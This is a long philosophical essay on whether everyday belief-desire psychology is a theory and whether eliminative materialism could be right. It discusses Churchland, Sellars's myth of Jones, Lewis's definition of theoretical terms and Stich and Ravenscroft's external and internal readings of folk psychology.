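# Is folk psychology a theory, and could it be eliminated?

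## What do eliminativists claim, and why must folk psychology be a theory for them to be right?

Folk psychology is the everyday way of describing, explaining and predicting people by what they believe, want, hope and fear. Since the 1950s many philosophers have held that it is an informal theory about the hidden causes of behaviour, one that people pick up as they grow up. A few of them have suggested that the theory is false and that beliefs and desires do not exist. Other philosophers deny that folk psychology is a theory.

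Suppose Anna is looking through the peephole in her front door. If someone asks why, they will probably be satisfied to hear that she thinks someone is knocking. This example, from Stich and Ravenscroft's *What is folk psychology?* (1994), looks uncontentious. Anyone who gives this explanation attributes a propositional attitude to Anna, which is a mental state made up of an attitude and the claim it is directed at. Anna's attitude is belief, though she might have hoped or feared that someone was knocking. The claim that someone is knocking is the content of her belief, and it makes the belief true or false. If a loose shutter made the noise, her belief is false, but it explains her walk to the door just as well. Desires also have content, and the world either satisfies them or doesn't.

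The explanation also depends on an unstated desire. Anna presumably wants to know who is there; if she had wanted to avoid visitors, the same belief would have kept her away from the door. The remark about the peephole seems to rely on a generalisation, roughly that people who want something, and believe that a certain act will get it, tend to do that act unless something interferes. The philosopher David Lewis called such generalisations platitudes, because nearly everyone accepts them and knows that others do. William Lycan gives another example, "People don't like having their toes stepped on."

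Eliminativism is the view that propositional attitudes do not exist, because the theory that posits them is radically false. The philosopher Paul Churchland gave its best-known statement in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), where he expected a completed neuroscience to displace the everyday conception of the mind. On this view Anna has no belief about the door and never had a belief about anything. Processes in her brain take her to the peephole, but none of them is a belief, however one describes it. This is stronger than the claim that beliefs are brain states, which accepts that beliefs exist and says what they are made of. Early eliminativists blurred the difference. Richard Rorty suggested in 1965 both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. Lycan and George Pappas argued convincingly in 1972 that the two suggestions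 are incompatible.

Historians ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that if eliminativism is right, neither answer can be correct, since Lincoln had no desires or thoughts. Perhaps because the consequences would be so large, hardly anyone accepts the view without reservation. Lycan reports that its main supporters, Paul and Patricia Churchland and sometimes Stephen Stich, treat it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

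Many critics argue that asserting eliminativism is self-refuting, because nobody can assert it without believing it. But the rule that people believe what they sincerely assert is part of folk psychology, and eliminativists expect some other account of assertion. Lycan, who rejects eliminativism, calls this objection hopeless. Paul Boghossian argues more carefully that arguments against the content of thoughts work equally well against the content of sentences, and so leave eliminativists without the notion of truth they need to call anything false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that even this argument shows only that eliminativism is implausible, not that it is incoherent.

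### The argument in four steps

Stich and Ravenscroft found that eliminativists typically make four claims:

1. "Belief", "desire" and similar words are theoretical terms of a commonsense theory of the mind, folk psychology.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken, and much of what it implies about the causes of behaviour is false.
3. A mature science of the mind and brain will make no use of beliefs and desires.
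4. Beliefs, desires and the rest do not exist.

Churchland argues that folk psychology is mistaken, first because it leaves much unexplained, such as sleep, memory, mental illness and the way infants learn. He adds that it has hardly improved since Sophocles. These failings count against folk psychology only if it is a theory, so his charge that it is false depends on that claim.

After that, the order of the argument is less clear. Sometimes eliminativists seem to infer directly from the theory's falsehood that beliefs do not exist, and then that mature science will not mention them, since a science should not invoke what does not exist. At other times they use the theory's falsehood to support the prediction about science, and must then use that prediction to support the denial that beliefs exist. Stich and Ravenscroft remark that explicit arguments for this last part of the argument are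 hard to find.

Beliefs could be real even if psychology never mentions them, just as gardens contain weeds although botany has no such category. William Ramsey uses the example of weeds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* to distinguish a science finding that an everyday category is badly drawn from it finding that nothing belongs to that category.

The direct route from "the theory is false" to "its posits do not exist" also has a gap. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they rejected much of what people had believed about it, but nobody concluded that light does not exist. People's theory of demons was also false, but in that case we concluded that demons do not exist, because nothing in a modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit. The eliminativist therefore needs a further premise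 to show that beliefs are more like demons than like light.

The usual candidate is a premise about how words refer. Churchland held that a theoretical term gets its meaning from the network of laws in which it figures. If so, "belief" refers only to something that at least nearly fits the folk theory, and if that theory is false enough, the word refers to nothing. Mark Pinder, discussing Churchland's argument, contrasts this assumption with causal-historical theories of reference. On those theories, a word refers to whatever someone first attached it to, as long as later speakers acquired it through an unbroken chain of users. Those speakers can be badly wrong about the thing and still be talking about it. "Belief" could then refer to some state of Anna's brain even if most of what people say about beliefs is untrue.

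An eliminativist who rejects the causal-historical picture of reference must still say how closely a theory's description has to fit something for its terms to refer to it, and there is no agreed standard. Stich, once a leading eliminativist, later gave up the argument largely because he saw no principled way to tell which words refer. Ramsey answers that nobody needs a finished theory of reference to know that "demon" refers to nothing. That is fair, but demons are an easy case and don't settle whether "belief" refers to anything.

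Lycan argues more generally that every argument for eliminativism, however much neuroscience it contains, relies on at least one philosophical principle connecting scientific findings with non-existence. He thinks that no such principle could ever be as credible as the plain fact that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa. Philosophy may not always be so weak, but his argument shows how hard it is to choose the connecting principle. It will have the form "if someone believes that it is raining, then ...", and the eliminativist must complete it with something that science could show to be missing. Suppose it ends "other things being equal, she is disposed to say so". Few would deny that this is part of what belief means, but it is hard to imagine scientists discovering that people have no such dispositions. Suppose instead it ends "some state of her brain has the content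 that it is raining". Science might be able to show that no brain state has that content, but behaviourists denied that belief requires any inner state, and they were not contradicting themselves. The more the eliminativist builds into belief to make it refutable, the easier it is to reply that belief never involved so much.

### Why it matters whether folk psychology is a theory

A bread recipe can produce bad loaves, but it cannot be false, because it contains no claims. If people understand Anna using something like a recipe, a skill that contains no statements about what goes on inside her, then no discovery about her brain can contradict it. Stich and Ravenscroft base their paper on this point. They add that "folk psychology" has more than one meaning, so the mechanism in people's heads might contain no claims even if the platitudes they assent to contain many.

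Eliminativists also need folk psychology to be a theory so that they can answer the appeal to introspection. Most people would say that they know they have beliefs because they notice them in themselves. If Anna's sincere report that she thinks someone is knocking guaranteed that she does think so, beliefs would exist and eliminativism would be false. Churchland replies that such a report applies a learned set of concepts to one's own inner states and is only as reliable as those concepts. People were once certain that they saw the sphere of the heavens turning. His reply builds on Wilfrid Sellars's 1956 myth of Jones, a story in which an imaginary genius invents thoughts as a hypothesis about his neighbours and then teaches them to report their own. If beliefs are also posits of a theory, people could sincerely report having them even if they did not exist.

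Many opponents have therefore attacked the opening claim, that folk psychology is an empirical theory. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, accept that Churchland's argument is valid but reject this claim. Lycan thinks that a successful objection of this sort would undercut every known defence of eliminativism, but he does not use it because he believes that folk psychology is a theory. He adds that the objection would not show eliminativism to be false, since a view can be true even when the arguments for it are bad.

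Ramsey argues that eliminativism never strictly needed folk psychology to be a theory. It needs only that people have a concept of belief that sets some conditions for being a belief, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. He gives the example of cherubs. Presumably no one ever proposed them as part of a quasi-scientific theory, but that is no reason to think they might exist.

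So folk psychology does not have to be a theory for eliminativists to be right. A theory is the easiest target for them, because a theory about the causes of behaviour commits its holders to causes of a certain kind. But they could equally attack an assumption built into a concept, provided that the assumption could turn out false. A critic who shows that talk of beliefs is not a theory therefore also has to show either that it requires nothing that might not exist, or that it requires so little that people surely meet the requirements.

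### Attributing a belief and having one

Much of the dispute treats two questions as one. The first is how an onlooker, such as Anna's neighbour, comes to think that Anna believes someone is knocking. Philosophers and psychologists call this mindreading, whatever method the onlooker uses. The second is what has to be the case for Anna to have that belief.

Explaining how an onlooker judges what Anna believes need not settle anything about Anna. A complete account of how a shopper tests melons by thumping them would not explain what ripeness is. Similarly, the neighbour may conclude that Anna believes something by imagining herself in Anna's place, without using a theory. That leaves open whether Anna must have a particular kind of inner state for that conclusion to be true, and whether she has one.

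The independence holds in the other direction too. Two people can agree that the neighbour uses a theory and disagree about how much the theory commits him to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) uses Peter Langland-Hassan's labels, heavy-duty and light-duty, for the two sides of this disagreement. Jerry Fodor holds the heavy-duty view that belief talk requires inner states that have content and cause behaviour. Daniel Dennett holds a light-duty view. He treats belief talk as a quick method of prediction that picks up real patterns in what people do, and he thinks beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. Findings in neuroscience could count against Fodor's version far more easily than Dennett's.

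The main accounts of folk psychology address different questions. Theory-theory and simulation theory are both about how people understand others. According to theory-theory, people use a theory, explicit or tacit, of inner states and their causal links. Simulation theorists think people instead run their own thinking on pretended inputs, without consulting a theory. Interpretivism is about what it is to have beliefs. Interpretivists hold that having beliefs consists in being a creature whose behaviour is best made sense of by ascribing them. Some philosophers in the tradition of Wittgenstein and Ryle regard belief talk as a practice that involves a great deal of warning, promising and congratulating, and much less hypothesis than Churchland supposed. On narrative accounts, people learn to explain what others do by their reasons through telling and hearing stories. Pluralists think that everyday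 understanding has several methods and uses, and that no single account covers them all.

Artificial neural networks entered this argument well before the current language models. A network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of differing strength. In a trained network, a training procedure has adjusted these strengths slightly, over a very large number of examples, until the network produces the desired outputs. Large language models are trained networks. No programmer writes into them the sentence that Paris is the capital of France, and what a network has learned may be spread across a great many connections, each of which also contributes to other answers.

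In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon argued, as Stich later summarized it, that certain network models of memory are incompatible with the commonsense conception of propositional attitudes. In those models, no separate item represents a single claim and has its own causal effects. If human memory is like that, they reasoned, people have no propositional memories of the sort folk psychology describes. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied in 1994 that a sophisticated enough analysis can identify the causally relevant pieces of information. Dennett and John Heil had already replied that folk psychology never required separate items. Evidence from inside a network can bear only on Forster and Saidel's reply, because Dennett and Heil's is about what belief requires.

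Trained networks also matter because they might have beliefs themselves. A state inside a system counts as belief-like here if it has content, tracks the truth, fits with other such states and guides what the system does. Suppose that a network answers questions much as a well-informed person would, but researchers find no belief-like states inside it. Anyone who thinks that belief requires such states must conclude that the network has no beliefs, and must wonder whether a similar search would find any in Anna. Someone who thinks that the right pattern of behaviour is enough can accept the finding and still ascribe beliefs to both the network and Anna.

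## Why would anyone think that belief and desire are theoretical concepts?

Anna seems simply to notice her belief that someone is knocking, rather than positing it as a physicist posits electrons to explain what her instruments record. The dominant view in philosophy since Descartes has been that people know their own minds first and best, and that they learn what a thought is by having thoughts and attending to them. If that is right, belief is not a theoretical concept, and eliminativists are mistaking a familiar fact for a hypothesis.

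### Sellars's myth of Jones

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, delivered as lectures in London in 1956, Sellars argued that nobody could learn what a thought is by noticing thoughts. A person must already have the concept of a cow to notice something as a cow, so the concept cannot come from noticing. A parent can at least point to a cow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains why thoughts are harder. Anna cannot learn the concept from her own thoughts, because she would need it to notice them, or from her neighbour's, because she cannot observe them.

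Sellars answered with what he called anthropological science fiction. He imagines prehistoric people whose language describes only public objects and their public properties. They can say what someone would do if it rained, or would have done if the deer had run the other way, so they can describe one another's habits in detail. They have thoughts and sensations, but no words for them. Sellars calls their language Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, who had tried to analyse talk of the mind as talk of how people behave and are disposed to behave.

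Sellars then adds talk about meaning. The ancestors learn to say what an utterance means, for example that it is raining, and whether the utterance is true or false. Thoughts are about things, and the ancestors can now describe at least speech that way. Sellars also lets them build crude theories that explain what they observe by positing things they do not observe.

At this point a genius called Jones appears. He wonders why people often act intelligently in silence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone changing a kitchen faucet, who reads out an instruction, announces the next step and then works on just as purposefully without a word. Jones proposes that something like speech goes on inside people whenever they behave intelligently, and that this process sometimes ends in spoken words. When a hungry man says that here is something edible and eats it, the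 inner utterance, not the spoken one, causes him to eat. Jones calls these inner episodes thoughts. He says they have meanings, as utterances do, but involve no hidden tongue or inner sound. He does not know what they are made of, and his theory leaves open that they may turn out to be events in the brain.

Jones then teaches the theory to the others. Tom watches Dick and infers that Dick is thinking that it will rain. Dick can infer the same about himself from the same behaviour. Jones trains Dick by applauding when he says "I am thinking that it will rain" and Dick's behaviour supports it, and frowning when it does not. Eventually Dick can say correctly what he is thinking without observing his own behaviour. He now reports his thoughts directly, in words that came into the language as part of a theory. Jones later introduces sensations with a separate theory, modelled on physical objects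 instead of speech.

Sellars wanted the story to show that people can have direct and reliable access to their own thoughts, which he describes as privileged but "by no means either invariable or infallible". Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, argues that this access is privileged because people revise their reports of their own thoughts less often than their reports of other people's, though on a given occasion Tom may be right about Dick's thoughts when Dick is wrong. If so, the ease with which Anna reports her belief is not evidence against the view that the concept of belief began in a theory.

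It is less clear how Dick manages it. In *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?* (2006), Triplett and deVries repeat an admission from their earlier commentary that this step remains "rather troublingly mysterious". Dick can learn from applause and frowns when he is right, but that does not explain what he is responding to when he makes his reports.

A made-up history also cannot show where anyone's concepts really came from. *Wilfrid Sellars's “Rylean Myth” or “Myth of Jones” Argument* reconstructs the argument in numbered steps and shows that Sellars needs only a modest claim, that if people could have acquired the concept of a thought by theorising, then looking inward is not the only possible way to acquire it. Sellars ends by asking whether his myth is really a myth, and suggests that Jones is humanity itself on the way from the cave to the drawing room. This hints at a more ambitious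 claim, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

The story also covers less than eliminativists need. Jones posits thoughts, which happen at particular times, but Anna still believes that Paris is the capital of France while she is asleep. The story covers standing beliefs like this only indirectly, presumably as dispositions to have the corresponding thoughts. It hardly covers desire at all, since Jones takes the man's hunger for granted when explaining why the man eats.

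### Could there have been such ancestors?

Ausonio Marras argued that Sellars's description of the ancestors is incoherent. Timm Triplett, in his dialogue with Willem deVries, makes the more modest complaint that nobody could believe it, using hunger as his example. On a Sellarsian account, people notice for generations that anyone who goes without food hunts more vigorously. Then Jones observes that a certain leaf stops the hunting even after a long fast, and that a certain root starts it soon after a good meal. He guesses that something inside people is responsible, and so humans discover hunger. Triplett finds it absurd that people with gnawing hunger pangs would have needed a genius to tell them they were hungry.

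DeVries replies that a feeling can seize people's attention without their thinking of it as something inner. A man struck by an enemy, for example, attends to the enemy and to his wound. Lightning seizes attention too, and people can live with it without any concept of electricity. The ancestors can also say a good deal about hunger in their own terms, for instance that someone acts as if he had gone without food although he has just eaten.

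Triplett and deVries do not settle the matter, but Triplett's objection is much stronger for sensations than for beliefs. He thinks emotionally charged thoughts can be as intrusive as pains. He may be right, but Anna's belief about Paris does not intrude on her at all. We can fairly easily imagine people who had beliefs like hers but no word for them.

### Was Sellars a theory-theorist?

Many theory-theorists trace their view to Jones, yet Sellars twice denied that concepts of thinking are theoretical concepts. His denial is consistent with Jones introducing them in a theory, because Sellars used "theoretical" to describe how people know of a thing at a given time, not what kind of thing it is. People know of something theoretical only by inferring it from something else, and that can change. Triplett and deVries give the example of a Renaissance astronomer who at first has to infer the moons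 of Jupiter, as Galileo taught him, and later claims just to see them. Sellars was likewise willing to say that scientists see electrons in a cloud chamber, where the particles leave visible tracks. By that standard, thoughts were theoretical for Jones and stopped being so once Dick could report them.

Interpreters disagree about how close this puts Sellars to theory-theory. On one reading he is close to it, because people still explain behaviour by inner causes, as Jones did, and have merely learned to recognise those causes without inference. On another reading everyday explanation only resembles theoretical reasoning, so no scientific theory competes with it or could replace it. The first reading seems better on this point. As Garfield notes, Jones's theory is empirical and so might be false, and learning to make reports quickly does not make the theory behind them true.

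Still, Sellars was not an eliminativist. In his story Jones is roughly right, and thoughts really cause intelligent behaviour. Triplett and deVries call the eliminativist interpretation a serious misreading, and Garfield says Churchland, Paul Feyerabend and Rorty misread Sellars in this way. Garfield also notes that Churchland, Dennett, Lycan and he himself each claimed Sellars as an ancestor in a book, but disagreed about almost everything else, including whether beliefs are real.

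Garfield thinks that the eliminativists confused two kinds of remark. In "I believe that snow is white", the first three words add very little, because the remark is about snow. But someone who says that she now realises she has believed for years that her father wants to kill her is talking about herself, and only this kind of remark applies a theory to the speaker. The distinction is good, but it does not help a defender of belief very much. If Anna's "I think someone is knocking" is about the door, it does not report a belief, so no one can cite it as direct evidence that she has one.

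### Lewis's definition of mental terms

Sellars did not say exactly how a theory gives a new word its meaning. Lewis set out a general method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

His illustration is a country-house murder. A detective tells those present that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's business partner. Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X later met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe. Nobody has heard the names X, Y and Z before, and the detective never defines them, but everyone comes to understand them because they stand for whoever did the things in the story. Suppose those present then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that the story fits no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.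 This follows from what the names mean and what the three did, so they don't need to assume it for the sake of simplicity.

Lewis calls X, Y and Z theoretical terms only because a theory introduced them, though they name ordinary people. In the 1970 paper he says that theoretical entities are likewise things that people at present know of in a special way, not a special category of thing. Sellars agrees with him on this.

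To define mental words by the same method, one collects the platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another, and joins them into one long sentence. Lewis suggests that many of them have a common form. Someone who is in certain mental states and receives certain stimuli tends, with some probability, to go into certain further states and to move in certain ways. Write the long sentence as

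T[t₁, …, tₙ]

where t₁ to tₙ are the mental terms and people already understand all the other words. Now put a variable in place of each mental term:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ]

Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. It contains no mental words, and it is true if there are some states, whatever they are, that stand in the causal relations the platitudes describe. Lewis then defines all the mental terms together:

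(t₁, …, tₙ) = ι(x₁, …, xₙ) T[x₁, …, xₙ]

The symbol ι means "the one and only", so the mental terms name the states that jointly fill the roles, provided that exactly one set of states does so.

A toy theory might consist of two platitudes. A knock tends to cause the belief that someone is at the door, and this belief, together with a desire to know who it is, tends to cause a walk to the door. Replacing the belief and the desire with variables gives the claim that there are states x and y such that a knock tends to cause x, and x and y together tend to cause a walk to the door. The belief is x and the desire is y. Defining each partly by the other is not circular, because the version with variables uses neither "belief" nor "desire". Two platitudes would fit many pairs of states, but the full list of platitudes is supposed to narrow them down to one set.

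Lewis's account requires only that mental words now mean what they would have meant if someone like Jones had introduced them by proposing the platitudes as a theory, whether or not any such person ever lived.

Lewis used the definition to argue that mental states are brain states. If a belief is by definition whatever fills a certain causal role, and physiologists find that a certain neural state fills that role, then the belief is that neural state. He allowed that different states might fill the role in different species, or even in different people.

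The definition also settles what the names refer to if nobody fits the story exactly. Suppose the detective got one time wrong, and Y actually went up to the attic at 11:37. The story is then true of nobody, but it is nearly true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, so the names still refer to them. If no three people had done anything like what the story describes, the names would refer to no one. Lewis's scientific example, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Nothing does anything close to what phlogiston was supposed to do, so people say without hesitation that there is no such thing.

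Lewis did not hold eliminativism himself, but he thus gives it a definite form, as the claim that nothing in people comes near enough to filling the roles of belief and desire. He admits that nearness is hard to analyse but thinks it is easy to understand. That is true of a mistake of twenty minutes, but eliminativists and their opponents disagree about what would count as near enough for belief.

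Lewis also holds that the names refer to nothing if two different trios fit the story equally well. He thinks scientists can reasonably hope to avoid such ties. But if two sets of states in Anna's brain fitted the platitudes equally well, his definition would imply that she has no beliefs, which is hard to accept when either set would make all the platitudes true of her.

Anyone who holds a causal-historical theory of reference will reject Lewis's definition. Lewis also assumes from the start that beliefs are states with causes and effects, because the platitudes he collects are about what causes what. Someone with a light-duty view of belief would say that the platitudes commit people to much less than that.

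### Churchland's case that folk psychology has laws

Lewis largely takes it as given that everyday psychology is a theory, whereas Churchland argues for it. Churchland starts from the fact that ordinary people explain and even predict one another's behaviour remarkably well by citing beliefs, desires and fears. He says explanations presuppose laws, at least rough ones. Anna's belief that someone is knocking helps explain her going to the peephole only if such beliefs, together with desires like hers, generally lead to such acts. Otherwise, her belief would be no more relevant than the colour of her socks. He thinks predictions also presuppose such laws, as do claims about what she would have done if she had heard nothing.

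One of his laws links desire and belief to action. Let D(x, p) mean that person x desires that p, and B(x, p) that x believes that p. Let A(x, q) mean that x is able to bring it about that q, and M(x, q) that x does bring it about. The law is then

∀x ∀p ∀q [(D(x, p) & B(x, if q then p) & A(x, q)) → M(x, q)]

with the qualification that x has no conflicting desires and no preferred way of getting what she wants. If p is that Anna knows who is there, and q is that she looks through the peephole, the law yields the explanation that most people would give of what she does.

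Churchland then compares propositional attitudes with what he calls numerical attitudes. Adding a number completes the description "has a mass in kilograms of", just as adding a claim completes "believes that". Laws of physics generalise over numbers and use the arithmetical relations between them. For example, an object of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. Laws of folk psychology likewise generalise over claims and use the logical relations between them. Someone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, will believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. Churchland concludes that the two kinds of law have the same structure, and calls it a mystery that philosophers took so long to see that folk psychology is a theory.

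The parallel holds, but it proves less than he claims. The rule "Anyone who owes n pounds and repays m of them owes n − m" also generalises over numbers and uses arithmetic, yet nobody thinks that bookkeepers hold an empirical theory of debt.

A critic might also deny that people need to have laws in mind to explain things. A householder who says that frost burst her pipe has explained the damage, even if she knows nothing about how water expands. Churchland can answer that some law must connect the frost with the burst pipe, but she need not know that law, and it need not mention frost or pipes. The same could be true of Anna's neighbour when he explains why Anna walked to the door. Churchland has better evidence in that everyone already finds his psychological laws familiar when he writes them down. It is less clear what this proves, since people may recognise a generalisation they have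 never used.

He also argues that the view would explain what entitles anyone to think that other people have minds, a question philosophers have long asked. Other people's behaviour does not logically guarantee that they have minds, and one's own case is a single instance from which to generalise. If folk psychology is a theory, the neighbour's conviction that Anna has beliefs is a hypothesis that explains her behaviour, and the neighbour is entitled to it as long as it does so better than rival hypotheses. Even a Martian with a very different mind could reach it. This solution is attractive, but it shows only that the view would be useful to philosophers, and interpretivists have their own account of why anyone may ascribe beliefs to Anna.

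Many people find Churchland's laws too obvious to be discoveries. If Anna could easily look, thought that looking would tell her who was there, and had no reason not to look, but stayed where she was, we would start to doubt that she wanted to know, so it can seem that nothing could count against the law. Churchland replies that the laws of folk psychology are not true by definition. Lewis's method suggests a better reply, because it works even if each law is a truism. It sounds trivial that X gave Z the lead pipe once we know how X got that name, but it is still a substantive claim that anyone gave anyone a lead pipe.

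Rudolf Carnap, on whose work Lewis built, divided a theory into two claims. The first is that some things fill the roles the theory describes, and evidence can refute it. The second is that if some things do fill those roles, the theory's terms name them. This second claim is true because of what the terms mean, and it gives no information about the world. It is why the laws of folk psychology sound like truisms, but eliminativists deny the first claim. Debt differs from belief in this respect only if belief requires more than debt does. Debts exist if people keep accounts and expect repayment, and on a sufficiently undemanding view of belief, something similar is true of beliefs.

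The escape clauses are a bigger problem. Churchland's law about inference holds "barring confusion, distraction, etc.", and nobody can list everything the "etc." covers. If Anna does not look, someone can always suggest that she preferred to wait. A law that people act in a certain way unless something prevents them risks having no content.

Physicists also use qualified laws. A planet follows an exact ellipse only if nothing but the sun pulls on it. But physicists can list the other bodies and calculate their pull using the same theory. Folk psychology, by contrast, has no account of how a stroke or a bee sting might stop Anna on her way to the door.

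Still, the clauses have content, because Anna's neighbour can often find out whether she was distracted without first checking whether she looked. Lewis's platitudes describe only what people tend to do, so one exception does not refute them. Such loose generalisations can still explain and predict, which is all that Churchland's argument requires of them. Their looseness also makes them hard to refute with particular cases of behaviour. Churchland relies instead on how much folk psychology leaves unexplained, and he concedes that these failures do not yet show it to be false.

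## Does "folk psychology" name what people say about minds or the mechanism they use?

Jones set out his theory and taught it to the others, but nobody taught Anna's neighbour a theory of the mind. If someone asked him for its principles, he would not understand the question. Stich and Ravenscroft see this as a problem for Sellars, whose argument requires that people who had learned Jones's theory would talk about the mind just as people do now. People who had learned a theory as children would presumably mention it sometimes, or appeal to it when disagreeing about someone's motives, but hardly anyone does.

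### A theory that nobody can state

Cognitive scientists often explain a skill by supposing that the brain stores information about how to exercise it. This information is tacit if the person uses it but cannot report it. If people understand one another using a tacit theory, we should not expect them to be able to state it.

In 1968 Fodor illustrated the idea with a story about how people tie their shoes. A little man in the head keeps a library. When someone decides to tie her shoes, he fetches the book on shoe-tying, reads the first instruction and presses a button that makes her left hand take hold of the lace, then carries on through the remaining instructions. Nobody has a little man in the head, and taking hold of a lace is a complicated task, so Fodor gives the little man assistants with smaller tasks, and gives them assistants in turn, until the tasks are so simple that the nervous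 system can do them without instructions. The woman tying her shoes never needs to know what is in the book.

Theory-theorists often compare folk psychology to grammar. English speakers can tell that "Anna is likely to leave" is a normal sentence and "Anna is probable to leave" is not, but few can say why. Noam Chomsky explains this by saying that they tacitly know a grammar, though most would need a course in linguistics to understand it if it were written down. Lewis made the same comparison in 1994, when he wrote that folk psychology is common knowledge but tacit, and that finding its principles takes more than gathering platitudes. Ravenscroft, who wrote the 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, finds these remarks too cryptic to show Lewis's final view.

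Stich and Ravenscroft give two reasons to think that the tacit information differs from the platitudes. First, people agree that someone in a bar who wants a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. They agree just as readily about tea or soup, and nobody could store all such claims separately, so they probably store a few abstract principles that imply them. Second, the principles people can state or recognise are probably too few to explain everything they do. For example, when a baseball umpire throws out a star player, spectators immediately look towards the team's hot-tempered manager. The first reason is convincing, but the second is an extrapolation from other skills that psychologists have studied and could be wrong.

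On an external reading, "folk psychology" means people's platitudes about minds, or a theory that systematises them. On an internal reading, it means whatever in people's heads enables them to understand one another. Theorists of language disagree about grammars in a similar way. Some, including Stich in 1972, require only that a grammar fit speakers' judgements and be reasonably simple. Chomsky and Fodor also require that speakers have the grammar in their heads and use it. Philosophers have often not said which reading of "folk psychology" they intend, and Hartner, in *Folk Psychology Revisited*, complains that much of the literature bears only indirectly on how ordinary people think about minds.

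### What people say about minds

The simplest external reading identifies folk psychology with platitudes about the mind. Platitudes are claims and can be false, so eliminativists have something to attack. But it is unclear which claims folk psychology includes, because nobody has settled how widely people must accept a claim before it counts as a platitude. Lewis relied on his own sense of what everyone accepts. Ravenscroft objects that what people accept is an empirical question, which Lewis did no research to answer. People may, for instance, think of pain mainly as a feeling that only happens to have its usual causes and effects. If so, their platitudes would not support Lewis's definition of pain by its causal role.

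Because there are so many platitudes, a theorist may prefer to identify folk psychology with a short list of principles that implies them, and those principles may involve concepts that ordinary people have never heard of. Stich and Ravenscroft give an example of a platitude: if someone believes that all scorpions are poisonous and learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, they will typically come to believe that the pet is poisonous. One theorist might explain this by positing sentences in the brain that combine according to their logical form. Another might say that a belief rules out certain possibilities, and that the first two beliefs together rule out every possibility in which the pet is not poisonous. Both accounts imply the platitude, but if neuroscientists found no sentences in the brain, that would be evidence against only the first account.

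Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that there may be many equally good ways to systematise the platitudes, so that eliminativists have no determinate target. This would not matter if the evidence went against the platitudes, because any theory that implies a false platitude is also false. But it is hard to imagine evidence that people who want a beer do not typically order one. Eliminativists have instead attacked deeper assumptions, such as the assumption that memory contains a separate item for each thing a person believes, and a theorist can often systematise the platitudes without these assumptions. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) defends a "minimalist" version of folk psychology that she considers compatible with even the most radical developments in cognitive science. If it covers the platitudes as well as a richer theory does, eliminativists have no good reason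 to attribute the richer theory to ordinary people.

A theory that fits what people say may also have nothing to do with how they understand one another. Marc Slors warns against the "model-model fallacy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists commit this fallacy when they describe a social skill as if it involved attributing mental states, then mistake features of their description for features of the process in people's heads. Stich and Ravenscroft suggest that the external target may therefore not be very interesting. That is true if the aim is to explain mindreading, but eliminativists want to know whether Anna has beliefs, and we could learn from the platitudes what that requires even if her neighbour never uses them.

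Folk psychology is often defended on the grounds that its predictions usually come true. The gap between the platitudes and the mechanism weakens this defence, because if the neighbour does not use the platitudes to make his successful predictions, someone still has to show that the platitudes would yield the same ones.

### What people use to understand minds

On the internal reading, whether folk psychology can be false depends on how the neighbour's brain stores what he knows. Stich and Ravenscroft give Fodor's little man a second book, so that one contains statements about minds, such as that people who want something tend to do what they think will get it, and the other contains instructions for using those statements to explain and predict behaviour. Physics students similarly learn both the laws and some methods for solving problems with them. If the neighbour's brain stores his knowledge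 this way, the statements can be false, and eliminativists have a target.

The neighbour may have only the instructions. Someone can learn the steps of long division without learning any explanation of why they work. The neighbour's brain might likewise contain a routine that takes in what Anna has seen and said and produces an expectation about what she will do. If folk psychology is only such a routine, it cannot be false, just as a bread recipe cannot be false, and the eliminativist's second claim, that it is a seriously mistaken theory, cannot be right.

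The brain might instead store the information in a form other than sentences, such as a network of simple units or a mental model, an inner structure that represents a situation by resembling it. Some of these structures are easy to translate into sentences. If someone remembers three friends' heights by picturing them in a row, there is little doubt what the picture represents. Others have no clearly best translation. The neighbour's expectations about people might depend on thousands of connection strengths, and many different lists of sentences might match them equally well. Stich and Ravenscroft think it would then make no obvious sense to call folk psychology true or false.

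An eliminativist who adopts the internal reading assumes that mindreaders store something like sentences about the mind. This is an odd assumption for anyone who also argues, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon did, from network models of human memory, because what people know about minds is presumably stored in memory too. Discovering that all human memory works like those models, with no separate item for each claim, would supposedly show that folk psychology is false. But on the internal reading, it would also suggest that folk psychology is not the kind of thing that can be false. An eliminativist who relies on this evidence should therefore adopt the external reading.

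### Can rules and networks be wrong?

Stich and Ravenscroft qualify their conclusion in a footnote. Even if folk psychology consists entirely of rules, they say, the rules may presuppose claims that could be false, and eliminativists might attack those claims. They admit that the notion of presupposition needs clarifying. A manual of exorcism might contain only instructions, such as asking the demon its name and then commanding it to leave. None of the instructions is false, but nobody can carry them out as written if there are no demons. The neighbour's rules might presuppose beliefs and desires in the same way.

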